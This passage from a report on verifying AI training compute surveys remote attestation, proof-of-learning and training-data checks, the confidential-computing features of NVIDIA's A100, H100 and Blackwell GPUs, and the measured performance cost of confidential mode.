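The verifier also needs a reference value to compare the hash with. For firmware, the manufacturer supplies one. For training code, the prover usually wrote the program, and if the prover also supplies the reference value, a match shows only that the prover ran what it said it would run. Someone independent has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash, which is easiest if anyone can rebuild an identical program from the same source and tools. Gloria Z notes that such reproducible builds are not yet the norm and are especially hard to achieve for AI software, which tends to be complex and secret. The common substitute is to have a trusted service build the program and sign the result, which adds another party to trust.

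Large runs add another difficulty because each chip attests only for itself. A thousand valid reports show that a thousand chips loaded approved code, but not which chips worked together or on what. Suppose a rule caps training at 10²⁴ operations. A prover could train a model for 9 × 10²³ operations, stop, and start a second run from the final weights of the first. After another 9 × 10²³ operations, the model would have used 1.8 × 10²⁴, though each run would appear to be under the cap. To prevent this, Shavit proposed requiring every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them. The verifier would check the initial weights in the training transcript, since the attestation report has no field for them. This requirement would also need an exception for developers who openly continue training an older model,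 with the earlier computing counted in the total.

Several provers could also pool their chips for one run, each contributing a small fraction. Shavit thought this most likely where a government can compel its companies to take part, and suggested that an international verifier treat all provers as one large prover. That requires many more inspections, and Shavit expected it to be feasible only for the largest runs.

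### The same complaint in 2004

In 2004, when the TPM was new and only some laptops had one or something similar, two research groups described the gap between a program's identity and its behavior.

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, observed that people who ask for an attestation want to know whether a program follows some security policy. The attestation in effect gives them only the program's name, so they must trust its vendor that it follows the policy. The method also handles updates badly. Users may install any subset of the available patches, so ten independent patches allow 1,024 versions of a program, each with its own hash. The verifier must either approve all of them or force users to delay security fixes. Haldar and colleagues also warned that the exchange must leave the two sides with a shared secret. Otherwise, someone could pass the attestation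 with an approved program and then switch to a different one.

Their proposal relied on a language-based virtual machine. This is not a simulated computer of the kind that a hypervisor manages, but a program, such as the Java Virtual Machine, that runs other programs written in a portable code. It works as follows:

1. Ordinary attestation, with hashes, covers the software up to and including the virtual machine, which they call the TrustedVM.
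2. The remote party sends the TrustedVM a request to check some property, and may send its own checking code.
3. The TrustedVM analyzes the application, or watches it as it runs, and signs the result.

Haldar and colleagues built a prototype in Java. In one test, a checker monitored the messages of a simple file-sharing program and confirmed that the program gave its own network address and that any file it offered existed. Exchanging 5,000 pairs of messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the checker. In another test, a server that distributed a search for large prime numbers first had the TrustedVM measure each client's speed and arithmetic accuracy. The researchers had no trusted hardware, so the chain of signatures started at the operating system.

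This approach is attractive for AI training because the verifier would review only one stable piece of software instead of every version of every developer's code. However, Haldar and colleagues held that this kind of analysis requires portable code, because native machine code has lost too much of its structure. The heavy arithmetic of AI training runs on GPUs as compiled code. They also tested only simple properties. A checker can easily compare two network addresses, but nobody has an equally clear test for whether a trillion words of text will teach a model to write malware.

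In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble were worried about market power. If a film distributor can demand to know exactly what software a customer runs, it can accept a few mainstream systems and refuse Linux. They proposed that a device instead attest to a property, such as strict separation between programs, without revealing its configuration.

A trusted third party evaluates a configuration S, decides that it provides a property P, and signs a certificate linking the two. In the simplest version, the security chip compares its own measured configuration with the S in the certificate. If they match, the chip signs a statement that the device has property P. The remote party learns P but nothing about S. In another version, which works with existing security chips, software on the device proves that it holds an attestation and a certificate that match.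 It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why.

Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, noted that both groups aimed to attest without revealing a system's detailed configuration, and that Sadeghi and Stüble differed in translating between properties and configurations. Their idea suits AI developers rather well, because a company could show that its secret training code is on an approved list without letting a foreign government see the code.

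Somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list. Sadeghi and Stüble did not cover how to evaluate properties, and judged that determining them automatically was difficult, if not impossible, in practice. They also pointed out that the security chip measures only a machine's initial state, so the scheme depends on nobody being able to maliciously overwrite that state later. The operating systems of the day, they noted, did not meet this condition. Property-based attestation therefore does much to protect the prover's secrecy but little to solve the verifier's main difficulty. No certificate about the program can distinguish a forbidden run from a permitted one if they differ only in their data.

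### Evidence from the training itself

Another approach is to examine the trail of intermediate weights that training leaves behind. In basic gradient descent, the standard method of training, each step computes

W(i) = W(i−1) − η · ∇L

where W(i) is the full set of weights after step i, L is the model's average error on the current batch of data, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Anyone who has the old weights, the batch and the settings can therefore repeat the step.

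Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into the protocol that Shavit later borrowed, in which a verifier re-runs selected segments of the training. They intended it for commercial use, to settle disputes over who owns a stolen model and to catch faulty or dishonest workers when a developer spreads training over other people's machines. To save effort, the verifier picks the segments in which the weights moved furthest, because Jia and colleagues expected a forged log to contain suspicious jumps.

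The protocol's security rested on the difficulty of running training backwards. Jia and colleagues argued that a thief with the final weights would need to do at least as much work to reconstruct a path to them as to train the model. But *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which all seven original authors co-wrote, soon showed that the protocol is not robust against cheats. It concluded that a provably robust version will not be possible without a better theory of how deep learning works.

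Even a repaired proof-of-learning would not meet the standard of Shavit's proof of training transcript, which must withstand a cheating prover who knows the true training history. That standard deliberately allows small errors. The verifier must reject a false transcript only if it differs from the true one by more than a set number of data points or a set distance in the training settings, so it need not reject one in which the prover has altered a handful of examples.

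The definition also has to account for the fact that a weight snapshot shows the verifier only one chip's shard of the model. A false transcript would need to match that shard but could invent the rest of the model. Shavit gives an intuition, but no proof, for why this should be about as hard as faking the whole model, because the invented parts would also need a believable training history. Provers would have to keep transcripts for small runs as well as large ones, because without a transcript the verifier cannot tell whether a shard came from a small model or a huge one.

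Shavit saw one advantage for the verifier even if no provably secure protocol is found. The prover must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will apply, so the verifier can keep some tests secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does not disclose all its methods. This secrecy may be hard to combine with the trusted cluster in Shavit's own scheme, because a company will probably want to read a rival government's test programs before letting them near its secret weights.

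### Looking for memorized data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed a somewhat easier version of the problem, which they called proof of training data. The prover must show which data produced a model, but not every detail of the settings. Re-running all of the training would take far too much compute, so they looked for tests that need little enough compute to apply to every segment of a run.

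Their main test relies on a habit of neural networks. Just after training on an example, a model predicts that example unusually well, and the effect then fades. Choi and colleagues measure it for an example d and weights W as

M(d, W) = (average error on data kept out of training) − (error on d)

and look at how much M jumps from one saved set of weights to the next. In experiments with the small language model GPT-2 and with models of 70 million and 1 billion parameters from the open Pythia family, the average M for each segment's data was highest at the first weights saved after that segment. The pattern was clearer in the larger Pythia model. If a prover invents weights or shuffles the order of its data, the peaks should turn up in the wrong places or not at all.

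The same measure can limit how much of the declared data the prover could have skipped. The verifier measures the jump in M for held-out examples, which the model never trained on, and finds the value below which the lowest tenth fall. It then samples the examples that the prover claims to have used in a segment. Suppose only 3% of them fall below that value. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, with 10% of them below it. If the prover had skipped a fraction κ of the segment, at least κ × 10% of the sample would fall below the value, so κ can be at most about 30%. This upper limit doesn't show that the prover skipped any data, and it would be tighter if fewer sampled examples fell below the value.

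The prover also commits in advance to a random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. This makes it harder to construct a false history that leads to the same final weights. Together, the tests can use as little as 1.3% of the computing in the original run, although a strong guarantee sometimes still requires re-running a small share of the steps. Choi and colleagues reported that their methods caught all the attacks known from the proof-of-learning literature, but said that the methods are not provably robust and would almost certainly miss a lie about a few data points. The verifier in their protocol sees the data and the weights, and they left doing the same checks in secret for later work.

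A more serious weakness of a test that looks for traces of the declared data is that it can miss data the prover used but did not declare. A model can show evidence of training on a million declared documents and still have trained on another thousand. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared their own approach with that of Choi and colleagues and found that Choi and colleagues' statistical approach does not reliably detect added data. This matters to a regulator because a developer hiding prohibited material would add it to a respectable dataset. Re-running the affected segment of training would expose the added data if the data changed the weights enough, but the verifier can re-run only a few segments and has no hint about which to choose.

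### Recording every step

Liu and Sharma were worried about unreliable machine-learning papers, not treaties, but their system, Witnesses, addresses the same weakness. It records every step of training and replays a random few while the run is still going:

1. For each step, the system hashes the batch of data and takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It computes the fingerprint by multiplying the weights by a fixed set of random vectors and hashing the result.
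2. It signs these records and links them in a chain, so that nobody can later remove or alter one without breaking the links.
3. With a small probability, 1% in the main experiments, it repeats the step from the recorded starting point and checks that the declared data and procedure give the recorded result.

Random checks are good at catching large-scale cheating. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being replayed, a prover with one false step escapes replay 99% of the time, one with 100 false steps about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one with 500 less than 1% of the time. The fingerprints stop the prover from altering the weights between steps, where no replay would find the change. In the experiments, the system detected inserted, removed and substituted data with near certainty at any scale that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model.

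The overhead was modest. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. However, that run used two GPUs, and a treaty would apply to runs on thousands.

Liu and Sharma also had to protect the recorder from the trainer, who controls the machine it runs on. They used obfuscated software, which is hard to reverse-engineer, and explicitly assume that the trainer cannot forge its behavior. A government laboratory might well be able to. Remote attestation is better suited to protecting the recorder than to judging a training run directly, because the recorder is a fairly small program that rarely changes. Outsiders could review it once and then use the hardware to confirm that it loaded. The prototypes that attest AI workloads on existing hardware divide the work in a similar way.

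In principle, cryptography could replace the recorder. The prover would supply a zero-knowledge proof that each step was correct, and the verifier would not need to trust the prover's hardware or software. Liu and Sharma consider the existing methods too slow, citing one that takes a little under a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters. Their own largest model is two hundred times that size. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang take a more optimistic view in the title of their 2026 paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Other proposals for checking training include *OVIG* (2026), which relies on gradient signals, and *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying the integrity of deep-learning training.

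### Proving that nothing else ran

Everything so far concerns declared runs and leaves completeness untouched. Shavit makes this point about companies that might volunteer transcripts of their large training runs: doing so would be useful practice, but it would not prove that they had trained no other models. (Liu and Sharma call their protocol "complete," but in the cryptographer's sense that every honest run passes. It does not mean that the prover has declared all its computing.)

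Attestation of confidential virtual machines can fail to reveal everything a server is running, even when the hardware works correctly. A server's report can show a verifier that one virtual machine loaded the approved training code, but the server's hypervisor can start a second virtual machine and run something else in it. The two are isolated from each other by design, so the approved one can't report on the other. A verifier could therefore collect valid reports from every server in a data center and still miss some of the work.

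A small part may be enough. Gloria Z gives the example of a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, that hides 1% of its computing. The threshold is 10²⁴ operations, which Gloria Z takes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit:

- total capacity: 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations per second
- undeclared share: 1% of 10¹⁹ = 10¹⁷ operations per second
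- time to reach the threshold: 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. The calculation assumes the hidden GPUs run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the job would take about 290 days, still less than a year. In a data center ten times as large, 1% of the GPUs would reach the threshold in under 12 days at full speed.

At full speed for a year, the 10,000 GPUs could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the threshold is about 0.3% of that. To rule out a hidden training run at the threshold over a year, the verifier must therefore account for roughly 99.7% of the data center's capacity.

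That would be demanding even if chips ran at full speed, and it is harder because honestly declared jobs don't use them fully. Suppose a declared run reaches 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. The verifier has to judge whether the other 60% was lost to ordinary delays, such as chips waiting for data from one another, or went to something else. An error of one percentage point in the verifier's estimate of the expected figure would be as large as the entire hidden job in the example. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a given workload should run on a given cluster as an unsolved research problem.

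Several methods could narrow the margin. Chips have performance counters that tally low-level operations, and a verifier could compare these tallies with the declared work. However, the counters can also leak secrets from inside a TEE, so the prover could reasonably object to their use. Power meters and network monitors give cruder readings from outside the chip. A verifier can also challenge a GPU to perform, almost immediately, a calculation that uses the declared model's weights. If the GPU's memory holds a different model, the GPU can't load the right one in time. Gloria Z hopes that combining such methods would make it hard for an operator to keep all its false accounts consistent, but lists completeness among the problems that have no settled design.

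All of these methods apply only to data centers the verifier knows about. Attestation can't reveal hidden ones, because the verifier can't send a nonce to a chip it doesn't know exists. Shavit proposed counting chips at the factories that make them. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could produce chips with features of 14 nanometers or smaller, the kind suited to efficient AI training. An international body could monitor their output, track each chip to its buyer, and keep a register of owners from which inspectors would draw their samples.

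## What the data-center GPUs of 2022 and 2023 contained

The early proposals relied on features of existing chips, most of which NVIDIA made. Its A100, launched in 2020, could block firmware that NVIDIA had not signed, but some A100s could not prove to others which firmware they had loaded. The H100, launched in 2022, could do both, but the software needed to use its confidential mode did not come out until 2023.

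### Signed firmware on the A100, and attestation on some cards

NVIDIA had strengthened its firmware security over several generations. Nertney (2023), in the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, starts with the V100, which checked at start-up that nobody had tampered with its firmware. The T4 also kept its firmware encrypted, which made it harder for attackers to search for flaws. In the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, NVIDIA added a separate security chip to the board to check whether a firmware version is still valid.

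NVIDIA's March 2022 product brief for the A100 plug-in card with 80 gigabytes of memory describes two roots of trust (NVIDIA, 2022). The one inside the GPU provides secure boot, secure firmware upgrades and rollback protection. According to the brief, it does not provide firmware attestation or key revocation by itself, so the A100 depends on a separate chip, the CEC1712, for both.

Some cards shipped without the second chip, the CEC1712. NVIDIA's undated customer notice, *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, says that the chip was in severely short supply, so the company would sell the A100 card and five other models both with and without it. NVIDIA expected the internal root of trust to be enough for most customers. Lenovo Press, the server maker's publishing arm, also lists A100s "w/o CEC." The two versions differ by a digit in the part number, so a verifier would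 have to check the part numbers of a data center's A100 cards to learn which ones could attest.

In spring 2022, Microsoft and NVIDIA also opened a limited preview of a confidential mode for the A100 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, with up to four of the GPUs per virtual machine. Microsoft describes the A100 in this mode as having a hardware root of trust with its own identity and certificate, a measured boot, and a security processor that signs reports of the measurements.

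This does not fit well with NVIDIA's documents. According to the product brief, A100 cards without the external chip do not support firmware attestation. When NVIDIA announced early access to the H100's confidential mode, it listed the on-chip root of trust and measured boot as new in the H100's generation, Hopper. In *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint NVIDIA and Microsoft talk from March, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) marked the A100's GPU attestation as "partial." The most likely explanation is that special firmware for the preview produced a limited report that ordinary A100 firmware did not.

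The preview had other gaps. It kept data in a protected part of the GPU's memory secret, but it did not hide the code or guarantee that nobody had tampered with the computation. The virtual machine around it relied on a TPM rather than a TEE. Still, the preview is a precedent for a retrofit. NVIDIA was already selling the chip when it wrote firmware that added part of a function the designers had not planned. The firmware reused hardware that stops people from copying decoded films out of the GPU's memory. A full confidential mode needed new circuits, which came with the H100.

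### Confidential mode arrived after the chip

NVIDIA (2022) issued its first product brief for the H100 plug-in card on September 30, 2022. According to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, an explainer by Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, the chip reached the market late that year, but buyers could not use its confidential mode until July 2023. That month, NVIDIA added the necessary software in an update to version 12.2 of CUDA, its platform for programming GPUs.

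The July release was for early access only. In a white paper dated July 25, 2023, Nertney warned that early versions might not support everything the paper described and recommended running only representative data and code on them, which in practice meant keeping real secrets off them. The general release came on February 23, 2024, according to the document history in the white paper's later edition, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). That was nearly 17 months after the first product brief and a month after CNAS had described much of the required functionality as widely deployed. Microsoft's H100 confidential virtual machines also went through a preview before their general release, according to NVIDIA's *Now in General Availability*.

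Confidential-computing mode was laborious to set up at first and required specific hardware. The *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) listed only one supported combination of CPU brand, operating-system kernel and hypervisor. Administrators had to change the server's firmware settings, compile a special version of the Linux kernel, patch it and compile it again. The mode worked with recent AMD server processors, but Intel's equivalent was available only to selected customers.

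An H100 also needed a recent enough version of its own firmware to run in confidential mode. Cards sold in 2022 could therefore gain the mode through an update, but only because NVIDIA had already built the circuits for it into the chip.

### From the fused key to a running job

Nertney's white paper sets out the main steps that bring an H100 into confidential mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University for the 2026 MLSys conference on machine-learning systems, later worked out much of the detail. Together they give this sequence:

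1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a private identity key, unique to the chip, into microscopic fuses and destroys all other copies. It keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate for it.
2. Before a job starts, the host (the server's own operating system or hypervisor) writes the chosen mode to permanent memory on the card and resets the GPU. A baseboard management controller, a small separate computer used for remote maintenance, can do the same. After the reset, the GPU's firmware wipes its memory and sets up hardware firewalls.
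3. The GPU's internal processors start in a chain. The first is the Foundation Security Processor, whose firmware must pass a signature check by code in read-only memory. On boards with an external security chip, that chip checks the firmware too. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. A security processor called SEC2 starts last.
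4. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, opens an encrypted session with the GPU. The two use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method of agreeing on a secret key over a line that others can read.
5. Software in the virtual machine asks the GPU for an attestation report and checks it.
6. If the report passes, the user can mark the GPU as ready, and CUDA programs can run on it.
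7. The CPU blocks the GPU from reading the virtual machine's memory directly. The driver therefore encrypts each piece of data and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. The GPU copies the data from there, decrypts it and stores it in its own protected memory. Results travel back the same way.

Most of the GPU's memory is in this protected region. The firewalls stop the CPU and neighboring GPUs from reading it, and the GPU's arithmetic units cannot write anywhere else. Data and weights in the region are unencrypted, which lets the chip compute at full speed. NVIDIA considered the memory safe without encryption because it is in the same sealed package as the processor, where common circuit-tapping tools cannot reach it.

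Much of the firmware is not stored on the card. Gu and colleagues found that the driver contains the System Processor's firmware and supplies it each time the GPU starts. This makes updates easy to distribute, because a new driver includes new firmware. But a prover could keep an old driver and reinstall it, so rollback protection has to cover more than what is on the card. NVIDIA lists software rollback among the attacks that confidential mode should withstand, and the attestation report identifies the driver version.

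The driver and the GPU use the secret agreed in step 4 to derive separate keys for each kind of traffic. Gu and colleagues counted six keys for the System Processor, six for SEC2 and 32 for the engines that copy data, 44 in all. Both ends also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so a recorded message fails if someone sends it again.

### NVIDIA's certificates and reference values

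The check in step 5 uses a nonce, a signature and a comparison with reference values. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware should lead to a different key. The fused identity key certifies the attestation key but does not sign the report itself.

Gu and colleagues traced a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root. The GPU supplies the lowest two and the driver supplies the other three. The checking software replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could otherwise present a forged chain. Each GPU has its own identity certificate, so a verifier can tell individual chips apart.

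NVIDIA runs three online services for checking a GPU's attestation report. The first shows whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate. The second supplies the reference values, in signed files that NVIDIA publishes for each release of the driver and the card's firmware. The third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, does the whole check for the user. It receives the report with a random nonce of at least 128 bits, verifies the certificates and the signature, compares the measurements with the reference values, and returns a signed token containing the result. It stores each device's nonces for 24 hours to prevent replays.

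A user who doesn't want to rely on the remote service can run NVIDIA's checking software locally, though it normally still contacts the other two services. Nertney allows for systems with no internet connection, but warns that their information about revoked certificates may be out of date.

In all these arrangements, NVIDIA supplies the firmware, the certificates and the reference values. A cloud customer who already trusts NVIDIA's hardware takes on little extra risk by trusting its services too, but a foreign government checking an American data center may be less willing to trust the company. Firmware with the kind of back door that worried Shavit would pass every step of the check if NVIDIA signed it and published matching reference values.

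NVIDIA can revoke a GPU's certificate, which makes the GPU fail attestation. That matters to a customer who asks for an attestation report, but it would not stop the owner from training a model on the GPU in ordinary mode. Revocation therefore differs from the operating license that CNAS proposed.

### What the report measures, and what it omits

An H100 report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one component or setting, along with a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud group what the hardware measures as follows:

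- settings fixed at manufacture, such as whether debugging is possible and which firmware versions NVIDIA has revoked
- the firmware stored on the card
- the firmware that arrives with the driver
- the state of the firewalls and debugging interfaces after start-up
- settings that trusted software makes while the GPU runs, including the confidential-computing policy
- some further states that drivers or other software can change

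The report also lists some facts in plain text, including the card's model, the size of the protected memory and a log of events.

Users can request a new report at any time, and some of the records can change after start-up. This is better than measuring only at launch because a later report could reveal that someone had altered a firewall setting during a job, although it would not reveal a change to the training program.

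None of the records covers the user's programs on the GPU, the model's weights, the training data or the number of operations performed. An H100 that has trained a model for a month could return the same firmware and configuration hashes as one that has sat idle. The records omit the workload because the check relies on reference values known in advance. NVIDIA can publish these for its own firmware, but nobody could publish them for weights that change at every training step. In its current overview of the attestation services, NVIDIA likewise promises only evidence that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware.

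Evidence about the training program has to come from the CPU. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud showed how Azure could link the CPU's evidence to the GPU's. A small program in the confidential virtual machine adds the GPU's measurements to those in the machine's virtual TPM, and AMD's processor attests to that TPM. A remote party then receives one chain of evidence covering the virtual machine and the GPU. If the virtual machine's measurements include the training program, the chain also identifies that program.

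### The owner's switch, and the missing counters

The machine's owner can turn confidential mode off. Nertney's deployment guide gives the command, which sets the mode to "on," "off" or "devtools," a mode for software developers. Running it requires administrator rights on the host, which the owner has. The change takes effect after a reset, so nobody can switch modes unnoticed in the middle of a job, and the attestation report records the mode.

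This works well for a cloud customer, who can check the report and refuse to send data to a GPU in the wrong mode. A verifier can't withhold the data or the model, because they already belong to the prover. If the prover switches the mode off for a month, the verifier may notice that the reports have stopped, but the GPU keeps working. A governance scheme would have to treat missing reports as a violation or account for the chip during the gap in some other way.

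It is less clear whether an H100 in ordinary mode can attest. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud include "off" among the modes that a report can record, but they describe the GPU generating its report while it starts in confidential mode. This matters because a verifier might want to know only that approved firmware is running, without making the prover accept the drawbacks of confidential mode.

According to NVIDIA's manuals, full confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters so that nobody can use them to spy on a customer's program. A verifier therefore can't compare counter readings with the declared work. The mode also cuts off most of the data available to the maintenance controller, leaving only anonymous information about the card's health.

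The devtools mode turns the counters back on, but NVIDIA's sources differ on how much protection it keeps. Nertney's white paper describes it as full confidential mode with exceptions for the developer tools, whereas Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, like NVIDIA's early-access announcement, list the protections as off. Either way, the H100 has no mode that gives a verifier both full protection against the machine's operator and a working count of what the chip did.

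### What outsiders could reconstruct

NVIDIA published overviews of confidential mode but no full specification, and most of the GPU's firmware is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to infer how the mode works by observing it. Their server had two AMD processors and eight H100s, but their set-up could attach only one GPU at a time to a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA has released the source code of the driver that runs in the operating-system kernel, so they added code to it that recorded every exchange with the GPU. For closed software, they substituted modified libraries and observed which functions the software called. They then compared their observations with NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum posts.

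To test the firewall, the researchers wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and tried to read every control register it could address on the GPU, about 4.2 million locations. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of them, or roughly 333,000, returned a nonzero value. With the mode on, only 1,042 did, and nearly all the rest returned zero. The firewall evidently works, but NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 registers do. Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain why they need to stay visible.

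The researchers traced data along six routes between the CPU and the GPU. The contents of most messages were encrypted, as NVIDIA had promised, but some of the information used to organize the messages was not. A hostile host could see when the driver sent commands to the System Processor, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them by altering the command queue's pointers. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA. They didn't demonstrate a theft of weights or a forged attestation report.

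Gu and colleagues could not observe how the System Processor starts SEC2, because the final stage of the start-up sequence happens entirely inside the chip. They also could not determine which processor produces the attestation report. It is the Foundation Security Processor according to a talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft, but SEC2 according to the patents. The answer does not affect security against the host, since both processors are on the trusted side of the boundary.

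A more serious gap for a verifier is that NVIDIA has not released the source code for the parts of CUDA that start programs on the GPU and move the user's data. A monitor of AI training would be most interested in these operations. Gu and colleagues could see which keys this software requested, but could offer only what they called "reasoned speculation" about the rest. Shavit had hoped that suspicious governments could examine open designs, but only part of the H100's design is open to examination.

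### The H100 against Shavit's list

The next table checks both chips against the seven features that Shavit's scheme required. "Vendor control" means the function exists but only NVIDIA can change its behavior. "Not documented" means NVIDIA's papers on these chips do not describe the function, which leaves open whether NVIDIA could add it.

| Required feature | A100 plug-in card | H100 | Main limit on the H100 |
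|---|---|---|---|
| Verify firmware before running it | Present, under vendor control | Present, under vendor control | Only NVIDIA can sign firmware |
| Attest to firmware | With the external chip; partial in the Azure preview | Present | NVIDIA supplies the certificates and reference values |
| Prevent rollback | Present, under vendor control | Present, under vendor control | NVIDIA decides which versions to revoke |
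| Sign, authenticate and encrypt messages | In the Azure preview | Present, under vendor control | The session is with a driver in a CPU's TEE, not with a verifier's server |
| Let firmware interrupt the running program | Not documented | Not documented | No described way to pause training at random times |
| Let firmware read the device's memory | Not documented | Present, under vendor control | Observed only for small transfers that the driver requests |
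| Let firmware run code on the main processor | Not documented | Not documented | The user's software starts the programs |

The evidence for the sixth feature comes from Gu and colleagues. In confidential mode the driver can no longer read the GPU's protected memory directly, so the System Processor reads it at the driver's request, encrypts the contents and passes them back. Over the life of one virtual machine, the researchers recorded 453 such reads and 3,941 writes, and they timed transfers of 8 to 4,096 bytes. NVIDIA's firmware can therefore access the memory that holds the weights. But reading a few thousand bytes on request is a much smaller task than hashing tens of gigabytes at a random moment, and nobody outside NVIDIA can write the firmware to do that.

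The H100 is a better match for Shavit's fallback design, in which a CPU directs the logging. In confidential mode, the CPU has grounds to trust the accelerator's data, because its TEE has checked the GPU's firmware and shares an encrypted session with it. A logging program inside the confidential virtual machine could copy the weights out through the bounce buffer and hash them there. At Nertney's figure of roughly 4 gigabytes per second for this route, copying the GPU's full 80 gigabytes of memory would take about 20 seconds. The logging program would need no new GPU firmware, but it would protect against the prover only while the prover kept confidential mode on and ran all its training inside virtual machines that contained the logger.

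These findings do not apply to other companies' chips. Edgeless Systems says the H100 was the first AI accelerator with comprehensive confidential-computing features. If so, AMD's MI250, a data-center GPU from 2021, had no equivalent, and neither did the Tensor Processing Units that Google was using when the H100 appeared. Those chips could still have had secure boot or signed firmware, which are separate features. AMD's MI300 launched in December 2023, after the H100, so the claim does not cover it.

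### Several GPUs at once, and the Blackwell generation

Large training runs need many GPUs working together, and the H100 delivered less for this purpose than NVIDIA had first described. GPUs in one server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection. In March 2023 Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explained how two H100s in confidential mode would encrypt this traffic, using a bounce buffer in the receiving GPU's unprotected memory. Nertney's white paper described the same method that July.

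The first software releases supported only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode for several Hopper GPUs, called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of NVLink encryption to concern about performance. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the mode is limited to one type of air-cooled server, in which a single virtual machine uses all eight GPUs.

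Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, also encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs in a virtual machine. A training run on 10,000 GPUs would still need at least 1,250 of these virtual machines, each with its own attestation.

Blackwell's designers also wanted to do away with bounce buffers. A compatible CPU can admit the GPU to its TEE and let it read protected memory directly, while hardware encrypts the connection. This is faster and leaves less for the driver to protect piece by piece. All the components have to support it, including any switch between the CPU and the GPU.

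That support came slowly. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described direct access as a future feature in one passage, but as an available option in another. NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 describe a single-GPU Blackwell mode that still used bounce buffers and could not yet replace its encryption keys during use. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for the encrypted connection in February 2026, with more planned for later versions.

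These changes better protect data as it moves between chips, but they don't let a verifier observe more of the computation, because Blackwell's full confidential mode, like the H100's, disables the performance counters.

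## The measured cost of training in confidential mode

The amount that confidential mode slows training matters to a prover who must keep it on. Shavit remarked that a 1% overhead is far easier to accept than a 20% one. On a single GPU, confidential mode can slow running a trained model by a few percent or less, but one study of training on four GPUs found that it took more than eight times as long on average. Training and running a model differ in how much data leaves the chip, and the studies encrypted that data in different ways.

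### Where the delays arise

The GPU's arithmetic still runs at full speed, so the delays affect only data entering or leaving the chip. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, measured these delays separately in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They used one server with Intel CPUs and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, and ran each workload twice, once with the CPU and GPU protections on and once with both off.

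Copying data between the CPU and a GPU was much slower in confidential mode. Software on the CPU encrypts the data, using about one core at a time for each GPU, which limited transfers to roughly 10 gigabytes per second. In another test, transfers reached only 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 with the protections off. A program can avoid most of this slowdown by loading the model into the GPU's memory once and leaving it there.

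The CPU directs a GPU through a stream of small commands. Submitting a command also took longer in confidential mode, 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. A test program that submitted 181 commands per step took 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded the sequence in advance and submitted it as one bundle, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, the slowdown fell to 4%.

When training uses several GPUs, encryption also slows the traffic between them over NVLink. Asad and Grunseid timed an all-reduce, an operation in which the GPUs add up their results and each receives the total. Encryption cut its speed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. They report a 10% loss, but the drop between those two speeds is nearly 16%. Small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long with encryption.

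### Running a finished model

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured how much confidential mode slows inference, which is the use of a trained model to produce output. They ran three language models with the mode on and off on a single H100 and on a single H200, a version of the same chip with more memory. On the H100, with one request at a time, the mode slowed Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) by 6.9% and Phi-3 14B by 4.6%. The difference for Llama 3.1 70B was too small to measure. The largest slowdown on the H200 was 8.8%.

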